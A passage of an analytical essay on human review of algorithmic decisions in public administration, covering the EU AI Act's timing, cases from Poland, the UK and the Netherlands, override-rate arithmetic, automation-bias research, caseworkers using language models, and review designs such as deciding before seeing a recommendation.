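Neither article applies yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). Authorities may have longer for systems they already use. In *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law*, Mir (2024) calculated from the original text that they had until August 2030 to make those systems comply.

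The delay is one reason Mir expects administrative lawyers to be disappointed at first. The Act treats AI as a potentially dangerous product and leaves open most of the classic questions of administrative law, such as when an authority needs a statute before automating, whether software may exercise discretion and how courts should review the result. It also covers few systems. Its definition of AI excludes simple hand-coded programs, so neither Robodebt's averaging nor Maria's income check would have needed a stop button.

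A program that helps an authority decide whether to cut someone's benefit is probably high-risk under the Act, even if the authority calls the reason fraud. De Bellis instead reads the Act as excluding welfare fraud algorithms from the high-risk class, because Annex III makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. But that exception belongs to the entry on credit scoring, and the separate entry on public benefits has no such wording.

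Mir concludes that the Act is still an important step. Its duties apply whenever a high-risk system materially influences a decision, even one made by an official. People affected by such a decision can obtain an explanation of the system's role in it, which partly closes the gap that data protection law leaves when a reviewer has meaningfully reviewed the case. Member states may also add safeguards. Mir's answer is persuasive for systems the Act covers, but it doesn't help someone like Maria.

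Complying with Article 14 also does not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the *SCHUFA* ruling can apply even if the official has every power in the table and knows about automation bias.

### Job centres in Poland

Officials can have the power to override an automated decision but hardly ever use it. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, describes a program that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to measure how employable people were and help determine what support they received. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers, and the program calculated a score and assigned the person one of three profiles.

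The interview questions had fixed answers, with 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work, according to Niklas in *Profiling the unemployed*. About 2 percent of people received the first profile, 65 percent the second and 33 percent the third, which shut people out of most employment programmes. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes the criteria as non-transparent and notes that people could not appeal against their profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to receive the third profile.

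Clerks were allowed to change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. Researchers attributed the low rate to clerks' lack of time, their fear of trouble with supervisors and their belief that the program was objective.

Lack of time discourages overrides even if nobody forbids them. A hypothetical clerk who must finish 40 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 11 minutes for each. If accepting a profile takes one minute and justifying a different one takes 20, every override uses 19 extra minutes, enough time for almost two other files. A manager who looks only at the number of finished files will think a careful clerk is slow.

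Despite the clerks' acceptance, many job centres were dissatisfied with the program. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The centres could tell the ministry that they objected to the whole system, but a clerk who objected to a single profile had to do so alone and under time pressure.

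Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal on the fairly formal ground that parliament itself should have specified in the statute which data the program could use. The tribunal agreed in June 2018, and the government abolished profiling the following year. The ruling matters for the legal basis of such systems, but it did not decide whether a clerk who changes 1 profile in 170 really has the final say. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace discrepancies and behind-the-scenes decisions in the algorithm's development, which clerks could not undo by changing individual profiles.

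### One click to agree at the Home Office

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends which migrants' cases officials should act on, including for removal from the country. Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests, and the press reported on them in 2024. Officials could accept a recommendation by clicking a button, but to reject one they had to tick boxes for their reasons and write an explanation.

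Asking officials for an explanation discourages favouritism, and a collection of explanations can show developers where the tool goes wrong. But the Home Office asked for one only from those who disagreed with the tool. This made agreement quicker, and it gave supervisors written reasoning to criticise only when an official had departed from the tool. If the person affected later challenges an accepted recommendation, the record may show only that an official clicked to accept it.

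The Home Office replied that the tool follows rules to organise work and that a caseworker reviews every recommendation. Even if both points are true, the design would still favour accepting recommendations. Finding out how many officials it influenced would require comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who had to explain both accepting and rejecting a recommendation, or neither.

### A score without reasons in the Netherlands

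From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

An official cannot easily resolve a suspicion without knowing the reason for it. If officials had known that the system flagged a parent because childcare hours exceeded working hours, they could have asked about a long commute and closed the matter. With only a high score, they had to check everything and could never be sure they had dealt with whatever raised it. They also could not discount the applicant's nationality, because they could not see that it had affected the score.

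Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025) overstate the software's role when they write, in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, that risk-scoring algorithms falsely labelled thousands of families as fraudsters. The model chose whom to check, and officials decided what to do next. Much of the harm came from a strict interpretation of the law, under which parents who could not document a small part of their costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit, and from investigations that targeted all the customers of a childcare agency at once. A reviewer who could see and reject the score would have spared some families an investigation. Families already under investigation also needed officials who could depart from the repayment rule.

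### Losing the skill to disagree

Reviewers who rarely decide a case from scratch may forget how to do it. The European Parliament raised this concern while the EU was preparing the AI Act, noting in an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier that people who rely on AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has used the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 to show how automation can weaken the skills that people need when it fails. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, responded wrongly, and all 228 people on board died.

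The comparison with pilots is only approximate, because a caseworker has more time and can look up the law. But the same thing could happen more slowly in a benefits office. If experienced staff retire and their successors have only ever confirmed proposed results, the successors would still have the power to replace a refusal but might not think to question Maria's March income. None of the three administrative cases offers good evidence of this, partly because the Polish and Dutch systems ran for only about five or six years, but it is a reasonable worry about offices that have automated for decades.

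Outsiders can rarely tell from official documents whether reviewers still have the skill and time they need. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city's public register of algorithms, including the entry on a program that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. According to the register, caseworkers make the final decision. Eight participants from the city, ombudsman offices and civil society organisations helped map how the program worked in practice. They identified dangers that were not apparent from the register alone, including wrongful denials that people could not contest.

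### What a low override rate can show

The Polish figure of 0.58 percent looks like proof of rubber-stamping, which means approving the system's output without assessing the case. But careful clerks would also change few profiles if the program were nearly always right. The override rate combines three unknown quantities: how often the program is wrong, how many of its mistakes reviewers correct, and how many correct results they change by mistake. Written out, it is

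override rate = (share of wrong results × share of those changed) + (share of right results × share of those changed).

In the following invented examples, clerks review 10,000 profiles and change 60 of them. For simplicity, changing a wrong profile always puts it right.

| Program and clerks | Wrong before review | Mistakes corrected | Correct profiles spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
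| Accurate program, careful clerks | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor program, clerks who notice only glaring mistakes | 1,000 | 60 | 0 | 940 |
| Poor program, clerks who change profiles at random | 1,000 | 6 | 54 | 1,048 |

The most useful additional figure is the program's error rate. To estimate it, experienced officials could reassess a random sample of cases, including accepted ones, without seeing the program's result. If 10 percent of the sampled profiles were wrong, the program would have made about 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 cases. Clerks who changed 60 profiles could have corrected at most 60 of those mistakes, or 6 percent.

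Such a result would show that review had failed, but not why. The clerks might have clicked without looking, or they might have looked carefully but lacked the information they needed, like the Dutch staff who received unexplained scores. Time stamps help distinguish the two. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine them for signs of inattention, because a single decision will rarely prove automation bias.

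Authorities can learn more from variation in override rates than from the average rate. If an office assigns files at random and one clerk changes 5 percent of the results while the others change none, the difference comes from the clerks and not the cases. If a faulty software update causes many more mistakes and the override rate stays the same, the reviewers probably aren't catching them. Successful appeals are weaker evidence, since many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

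Sometimes nobody knows the right answer. Deciding whether a Polish jobseeker was employable was partly a prediction, unlike the factual question of whether Maria earned 1,650 euros a month. If someone with the third profile stayed unemployed, the profile might seem correct, even though it had also excluded that person from most of the help. Laux and Ruschemeier raise a similar problem about fairness, because the developer, the authority and a court may each apply a different standard.

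Poland's low override rate does not by itself prove rubber-stamping, but the complaints from job centres and the reported fear of supervisors make it more likely that clerks accepted profiles they doubted. There is little reason to attribute the rate to the program's accuracy. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), warn that restricted access makes it hard to judge whether the statistical models behind such systems are sound. The rate could also understate clerks' influence, because a clerk who foresaw a bad profile could have steered the person towards a different answer without recording an override.

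A high override rate does not prove that officials are reviewing decisions well. They may distrust a program that is more accurate than they are, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. An authority that rewarded overrides would soon get more of them, including bad ones. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with resource-intensive empirical tests of whether oversight works. Empirical tests are needed to show whether people override in the right cases, because a checklist can confirm only that an override button exists.

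### Blame without control

Fear of blame makes officials more likely to follow the program. If Maria's caseworker grants her claim against the program's advice and an auditor later disagrees, the caseworker takes the blame, whereas a caseworker who follows the advice and wrongly refuses her can blame the program. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, notes that people may follow a computer's advice to limit their own responsibility.

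However, following the computer may not protect officials if a case becomes a scandal. They risk becoming what Elish called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an official can absorb the blame in the same way, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. After the Air France crash, attention fell more on what the pilots did in the last few minutes than on the automation that had left them out of practice. An official who signs 120 proposed refusals a day is in a similar position, because they are formally in charge of every one but can examine hardly any.

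If officials did not have to sign decisions at all, there might be nobody accountable for them. Kastanas and Pavlidis recall the UK's school exams of 2020, when an algorithm downgraded thousands of students' grades and it was unclear whether the government, the exam regulator or the developers were responsible. People who receive a wrong decision need someone who is obliged to explain it and able to correct it, and they should not have to work out which contractor supplied the faulty data.

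Both concerns are valid, because answering for a decision is different from being at fault for it. The authority should answer to Maria whatever went wrong inside it. Personal blame for her caseworker should depend on whether the caseworker had the power, information and time to reach a different result. A caseworker who had half an hour and the payslips but never opened them is at fault. Fault for the amount of the Zhuhai traffic fines lies with whoever set it on the provincial platform, not with the traffic officers. Italy's rule that the deciding official "remains solely responsible" is risky because it assigns responsibility without ensuring that the official has control.

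Mir explains that under the AI Act, an authority that commissions a tailor-made system counts as both its provider and its deployer, so it cannot pass the design duties on to its contractor. But if the authority buys a finished product, the duties remain divided between it and the supplier, and an official who cannot override a result may not know whether to complain to the supplier or the manager.

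Senior officials sometimes take the blame too. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the responsible state secretary resigned in December 2019 and the whole government followed in January 2021. But a minister's resignation years later does little to reassure a caseworker deciding today whether to disagree with a score. The caseworker's willingness to disagree depends more on whether their own manager treats a reasonable override that proves wrong more harshly than a wrong refusal that followed the program's output.

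## Does human review make algorithmic decisions better?

To tell whether review improves decisions, one has to compare the mistakes that overrides correct with those they create.

Suppose a program gets a share *e* of its results wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of the wrong results, but they also spoil a share *f* of the right ones. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f.

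This is smaller than *e* only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f,

so reviewers must correct more results than they spoil. That is harder than it sounds, because a decent program gives them far more right results to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

Take a benefits program that decides 10,000 claims and gets 5 percent of them wrong. Its reviewers catch 30 percent of the mistakes and wrongly change only 2 percent of the correct results. They correct 150 of the 500 mistakes but spoil 190 of the 9,500 correct results, so 540 people end up with a wrong decision instead of 500. The same reviewers would be very useful with a worse program and do more damage with a better one:

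| Program's error rate | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 160 | 1,560 |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |

With these values of *d* and *f*, review helps only if the program is wrong more than 6.25 percent of the time. Real reviewers would probably change fewer results if they knew the program had improved, but an authority shouldn't assume that review that helped with its old software will also help with the replacement.

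The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 150 corrections all reversed wrongful refusals and the 190 spoiled results were all wrongful grants, an authority could reasonably prefer 540 mistakes to 500, provided it considered a wrongful refusal at least about 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful grant.

### Better than the program, or better than the official?

Researchers can tell whether human review is worth having only by comparing officials who use a program with the program alone. They also compare these officials with officials who have no program. Suppliers like to quote that second comparison, which shows whether the program is worth having.

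*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

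The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds in photographs with help from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people were right about 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

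They also found that showing people the AI's explanations or confidence level made no significant difference on average. This gives lawmakers less reason to expect explanations to make reviewers more effective, although an explanation may still help someone like Maria contest a decision.

These experiments used systems that are now several years old, and the results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular office. But the pattern counts against review, because people made the results worse when the program was better than the official alone, and that will happen more often as programs improve. Officials can still help if they have information the program lacks, and few of the experiments resemble a benefits office where a caseworker can phone the claimant.

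### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a reviewer follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Maria's caseworker would make this error by signing the refusal despite the payslips in her file. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

An online experiment by Green and Chen in 2019 is often cited as evidence that people handle algorithmic advice badly. They asked lay people to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released, and showed some of them a risk score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that participants who saw the score predicted better than those who did not, but still significantly worse than the score itself. Participants who copied the score would have matched it, so their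 departures from it must have spoiled more predictions than they corrected. In another experiment described in the review, participants changed their predictions after seeing algorithmic advice in only 7 percent of cases, which suggests that they were more inclined to stick to their own judgment than to defer to the algorithm.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested public-sector decisions more directly, in three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. If people trust computers too much, they should follow the algorithm more often than the expert. Participants did not do so in any of the experiments, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants respectively. They may still have used the advice badly, because people who defer too much to both experts and algorithms would produce the same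 result.

Participants in the second experiment did show selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person's group. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this may be because they ran that experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, when officials were unusually alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could return as memories of the scandal fade.

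Average correction rates can hide selective adherence. Reviewers who correct 30 percent of a program's mistakes overall may be correcting 50 percent of those that harm one ethnic group and 10 percent of those that harm another. There is some evidence of unequal overrides in courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Virginia, judges' departures from a sentencing tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black people, though such data cannot prove that bias was the cause.

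### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

Some of the best evidence from a real office comes from a software fault, which created an experiment that researchers could not ethically have set up with real children. Since August 2016, call workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline have used the county's 1-to-20 risk score when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the system wrongly read some of a family's records as zero, so some of the scores workers saw were too low or too high.

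De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. The workers took the tool into account. The county investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after it introduced the score, but afterward it chose more of the high-risk ones. Among cases that the correct score put in the highest category, the investigation rate rose from 58 to 71 percent.

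The workers did not follow the tool blindly either. The system labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. Even so, workers investigated only 66 percent of these cases, and 57 percent of those labelled by mistake.

They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score, but only about 30 percent of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, as the county offered services after investigating in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15 percent of the others.

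The workers therefore avoided many omission errors but were less successful at avoiding commission errors. They still investigated more than half of the families whom the system had wrongly labelled "mandatory". Except at the highest scores, they hardly distinguished scores that were too high from correct ones. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so the study provides little evidence about how workers would handle a program that was badly wrong.

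De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to their having heard the call and being able to open the county's records, which still contained the correct data when the program read them as zero. The workers had also learned to screen calls before the score existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and they did not know whether staff who had always worked with the score would do as well.

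### Judges and pretrial risk scores

Researchers have studied judges more rigorously in the field. In many American counties, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone without payment or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A local formula then turns these estimates into a recommendation.

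*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw the algorithm's assessment in each of 1,891 cases. Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a person required to pay bail would have done if released without it. This is called the selective labels problem.

Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose people are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees the score for only one group. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people, and 100 of them commit a new offence. With the score, the judge releases 720, and again 100 offend. Because the groups are alike, about the same number of people in each would have offended if released. With the score, the judge therefore detained about 20 fewer people who would not have offended, and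 released no more people who did. That is about 20 fewer mistakes, although nobody can identify the 20 people.

In the real trial, seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Following the assessment automatically would generally have been worse than letting the judge decide, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would not have offended. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

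The trial also measured the score's influence on the judge. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when the judge could not see it, and in about 25 percent when the judge could. The judge would therefore probably have made most of the overriding decisions anyway. Under the *SCHUFA* test, the judge would probably not be drawing strongly on the score.

An early analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

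*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there decided from paper files, without hearing the person or a lawyer. Their decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in about 58 percent of cases when they did not have the assessment, and in about 52 percent when they did. That difference of six percentage points is much the same as in Wisconsin. But the judge in Wisconsin was usually more lenient than the tool, while those in Utah mostly demanded bail where the tool recommended release.

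Imai and colleagues also question what counts as a mistake. A risk score predicts what someone will do if released without bail, not whether bail would change this. Some people will be rearrested either way, and for others bail may even be counterproductive. A judge who releases someone with a high score may therefore be right even if that person is later rearrested. Similarly, a program may correctly predict that a jobseeker will stay unemployed without showing whether a training course would help, so a counsellor who offers the course anyway has not necessarily made an error.

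Averages across judges can also be misleading. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 American judges who could override a risk score and found that some did better than the algorithm. The 2023 working paper put this group at about a tenth of the judges. All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the better judges paid attention to signs such as aggravating circumstances and violence against an adult, while the others were more likely to detain people with an address in another state, which did little to predict misconduct.

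This evidence doesn't prove that judges will always beat algorithms, because the Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated a more sophisticated model on past bail cases and estimated that it could have cut crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent, or detention by up to 41.9 percent. They did not test what would happen if judges could override the model.

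### Why laboratory and courtroom results differ

Laboratory experiments often find that people follow wrong advice, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In Virginia, the sentencing tool's influence declined over time, although one might have expected judges to rely on it more. They caution that the good studies cover few tools, mostly in the United States.

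Part of the disagreement is about measurement. An experimenter can plant a wrong recommendation and directly measure how many people follow it (*d*). Court records mostly show how often judges depart from recommendations, which does not show how many wrong recommendations they accept.

The kind of question probably matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as pilots reading instruments or doctors looking for disease. Someone could in principle know the answer to such questions. Research on the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, mostly concerns predictions, and even a good program often predicts wrongly. Judges can also reject a correct prediction because they consider detention too harsh. They are therefore a poor guide to benefits offices, where officials mainly establish facts, such as whether a payment is regular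 income.

Judges and Polish job-centre clerks also work under different conditions. Earlier studies found that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely more on software, while having to answer to others for their decisions makes them rely on it less. Judges are used to exercising independent judgment, often in public. The clerks, who changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles, worked quickly and feared trouble with their supervisors.

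The explanation most useful to an authority is that reviewers differed in what information they had. The hotline workers could compare a strange score with the call and the family's records. The Utah judges had no hearing, but they had the arresting officer's account of what happened, which the score did not use. Participants in an experiment often have little except the advice and their own memory, so when they follow wrong advice, they may be making the best guess available. The remedy would be to give them something to check the advice against.

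We should therefore not expect the courtroom results from a caseworker who sees only a proposed refusal and has four minutes to sign it.

### Caseworkers with language models

The programs in most of these studies produced a score or a label. A language model can instead give a caseworker a fluent answer to a legal question, which may be harder to doubt. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs in social services* with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who advise people on applying for food benefits but do not decide the claims.

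Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers asked them not to look anything up. A control group of 31 had no help, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion alongside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions into the test beforehand and set their accuracy at levels from 53 to 100 percent, so the results do not depend on the quality of any particular model.

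Caseworkers got 49 percent of the questions right without suggestions and 76 percent right with the most accurate suggestions, which were correct at least 96 percent of the time. They would have done far better still by copying every suggestion. The researchers call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

The caseworkers also followed wrong suggestions. On a harder set of 35 questions, they were right 38 percent of the time without help, 73 percent after a correct suggestion and only 18.5 percent after a wrong one. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy even on the few easy questions, from 75 to about 30 percent. Caseworkers said they followed the chatbot roughly 70 percent of the time, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and bad chatbots. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy.

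These results give real values for the formula. Caseworkers reached the right answer 18.5 percent of the time after a wrong suggestion (*d*) and chose a wrong answer 27.1 percent of the time after a correct one (*f*). With those values, review would improve on the chatbot only if the chatbot were wrong on more than 59 percent of the questions.

Current models do much better than that. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a test of 459 questions about food benefits, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93 percent. Suppose a chatbot with that accuracy answered 1,000 questions and caseworkers reviewed the answers as they did in the experiment:

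| Who answers | Wrong answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 620 |
| Caseworkers with the chatbot | About 396 |
| Chatbot alone | About 230 |

This is only an illustration, because the two sets of questions differ. The experiment also made review unusually hard. Caseworkers in an office can read the rules and ask the client for more details, which should help them catch mistakes and keep correct answers. More than a third of the participants failed a difficult attention check, so some of the spoiled answers probably came from carelessness rather than distrust, though tired caseworkers in real offices are careless too.

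The older findings seem to carry over to language models. As in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people using the AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The experiment also shows that the same group of reviewers can rely on the AI both too much and too little, in this case because they could not tell which suggestions were wrong.

A language model may be safer if it helps officials gather facts and leaves the decision to them. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool of this kind with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The model read the worker's and former employer's statements, suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions, which the officials could edit or add to. In alternate weeks the officials worked without the model. Together they produced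 788 drafts, mostly sets of questions, for real past claims, and experienced colleagues compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight officials found the tool useful, but it did not significantly improve the quality of their drafts and saved only four seconds on average. The colleagues tended to prefer the model's unedited questions to those the agency had originally sent. But the officials in the trial also wrote better questions than the agency's original ones when they had no AI, perhaps because they were more skilled, had no backlog or knew that someone was watching. An authority that compared the tool only with past practice might therefore have overestimated its benefit.

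Two of the officials had written weaker drafts than their colleagues without the model. With it, their drafts improved markedly, and both said it often helped them find new topics. The tool might therefore reduce differences between officials, though this is based on only two people. Magesh and colleagues had to use a small model that could run inside the agency's secure system, and a current one might do better.

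This approach would suit Maria's claim, since a suggestion to ask why her March income was unusually high could have led the caseworker to the overtime. But it depends on the model identifying the relevant details. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a Canadian child-welfare agency, found that language models could trace general themes in a family's case but could not correctly identify which notes concerned the goals set for the family, especially in complex cases. A caseworker who read only the notes a model selected could easily make an omission error.

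Officials may also stop using a tool, which short experiments cannot detect when everyone in them sees every suggestion. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot of a benefits chatbot in Los Angeles, and found that caseworkers' use of it tended to decline.

### What affected people consider fair

People may want an official involved even if that does not make decisions more accurate. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues studied this in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), using the example of a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists, then ran an experiment with 223 participants. Each participant read about a city where either software decided alone or a person and software decided together.

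Participants considered the combination of person and software more capable and more benevolent than software alone, and there were signs that they also thought it had more integrity. Those who rated the decision-maker's ability and integrity highly tended to rate the process as fairer, which may explain why human involvement made it seem fairer. Whether the software followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities made no clear difference on its own.

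Earlier research was less clear. Yurrita and colleagues cite two studies that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and software supervised by a person, who checked either all the decisions or only the uncertain ones. In a third study, where an official made the decision with advice from software, people sometimes considered the procedure fairer, particularly for simple tasks. People may value an official who decides more than one who only supervises, but three studies with different designs are not enough to show this.

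The participants in the 2025 experiment also judged a written scenario whose outcome did not affect them. Someone whose benefit has just stopped may care more about the result, or about being able to talk to somebody.

The participants also could not know whether the official in the scenario would correct more mistakes than the official introduced. An authority could therefore make its procedure look fairer by adding reviewers who make its decisions worse. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, warns that human oversight can create "a false sense of security" in this way. It is important to ask claimants whether they feel fairly treated, but an authority also has to reassess a sample of cases to find out whether its reviewers are helping.

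## Which arrangements keep human review from becoming a formality?

Maria's caseworker sees "not eligible" at the top of the screen before reading any payslips. An authority can change what the caseworker sees first, what they have to write, how much time they have, which files they get and whether anyone tests their work. Researchers have tried several of these measures, though seldom in a benefits office, and all of them require time or money.

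### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

The software could hide its recommendation until the caseworker has recorded an answer. The caseworker would then have to look at the evidence instead of starting from the recommendation and adjusting it, a habit psychologists call anchoring.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea online with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them.

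When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient only 8 percent of the time. Making them answer first, wait for the suggestion or click to see it raised this to 27 percent, but people with no AI were right 49 percent of the time. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, these obstacles made no significant difference. Answering first worked no better than waiting or clicking, and participants tended to dislike the designs that protected them best.

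Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, a system that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials there see its assessment and then confirm or modify it. In the experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In one case, the supposed AI contradicted the statements. In that case, 66.2 percent of the participants who gave their judgment before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who gave it afterwards.

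However, the first group then saw the AI's wrong answer and could change their verdict. Only 43.2 percent ended up with the right verdict, not significantly more than the 34.2 percent among people who had seen the AI's answer first. Only 10 of the 74 people in the first group adopted the AI's answer, but another 32 settled on "medium", a middle option that a caseworker doesn't have.

Having caseworkers record a judgment before they see the program's answer protects that judgment, but not necessarily the final decision. If the software keeps both answers, the authority can ask for a reason or have a colleague look at the file when a caseworker writes "eligible", sees the program's refusal and switches. The authority could also use the number of switches to measure how much the program influences its reviewers, which it cannot do with an override rate.

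Asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation can also make them stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (2022) found that radiologists who gave a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. They took no longer over the task, so time may be less of an obstacle than managers expect. The measure makes most sense where wrong recommendations are fairly common or especially harmful, as with refusals of benefits.

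### Combining two separate judgments

An authority could also withhold the AI's recommendation from the caseworker altogether. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice either, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues simulated this with more than 41,000 human judgments from earlier studies on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests. The procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. People who had already made up their minds accepted correct advice that contradicted them only 34 percent of the time, while the second person sided with a correct AI 71 percent of the time. The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong, but the AI was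 right in 77 percent of cases.

If people are right with probability *h*, the program is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the procedure gives the right answer with probability

h × p + h² × (1 − p) + h × (1 − h) × p.

The first term covers cases where the caseworker and the program are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. If the program is right 95 percent of the time and caseworkers are right 90 percent of the time, about 98 percent of decisions are correct, and 14 percent of files need a second person. If caseworkers are right only 80 percent of the time, 94.4 percent of decisions are correct, slightly fewer than with the program alone. In the ten datasets, between about a fifth and a half of cases needed a second person.

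The formula holds only if the caseworker and the program make mistakes independently. If Maria's caseworker and the program both start from the tax figure of 2,550 euros, they will agree on the refusal, and no second person will see her file. To avoid this, the caseworker would have to work from the payslips. For refusals, an authority could also drop the tie-break and grant the claim whenever the caseworker would. This would prevent more wrongful refusals but allow more wrongful grants.

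### Reasons for agreeing

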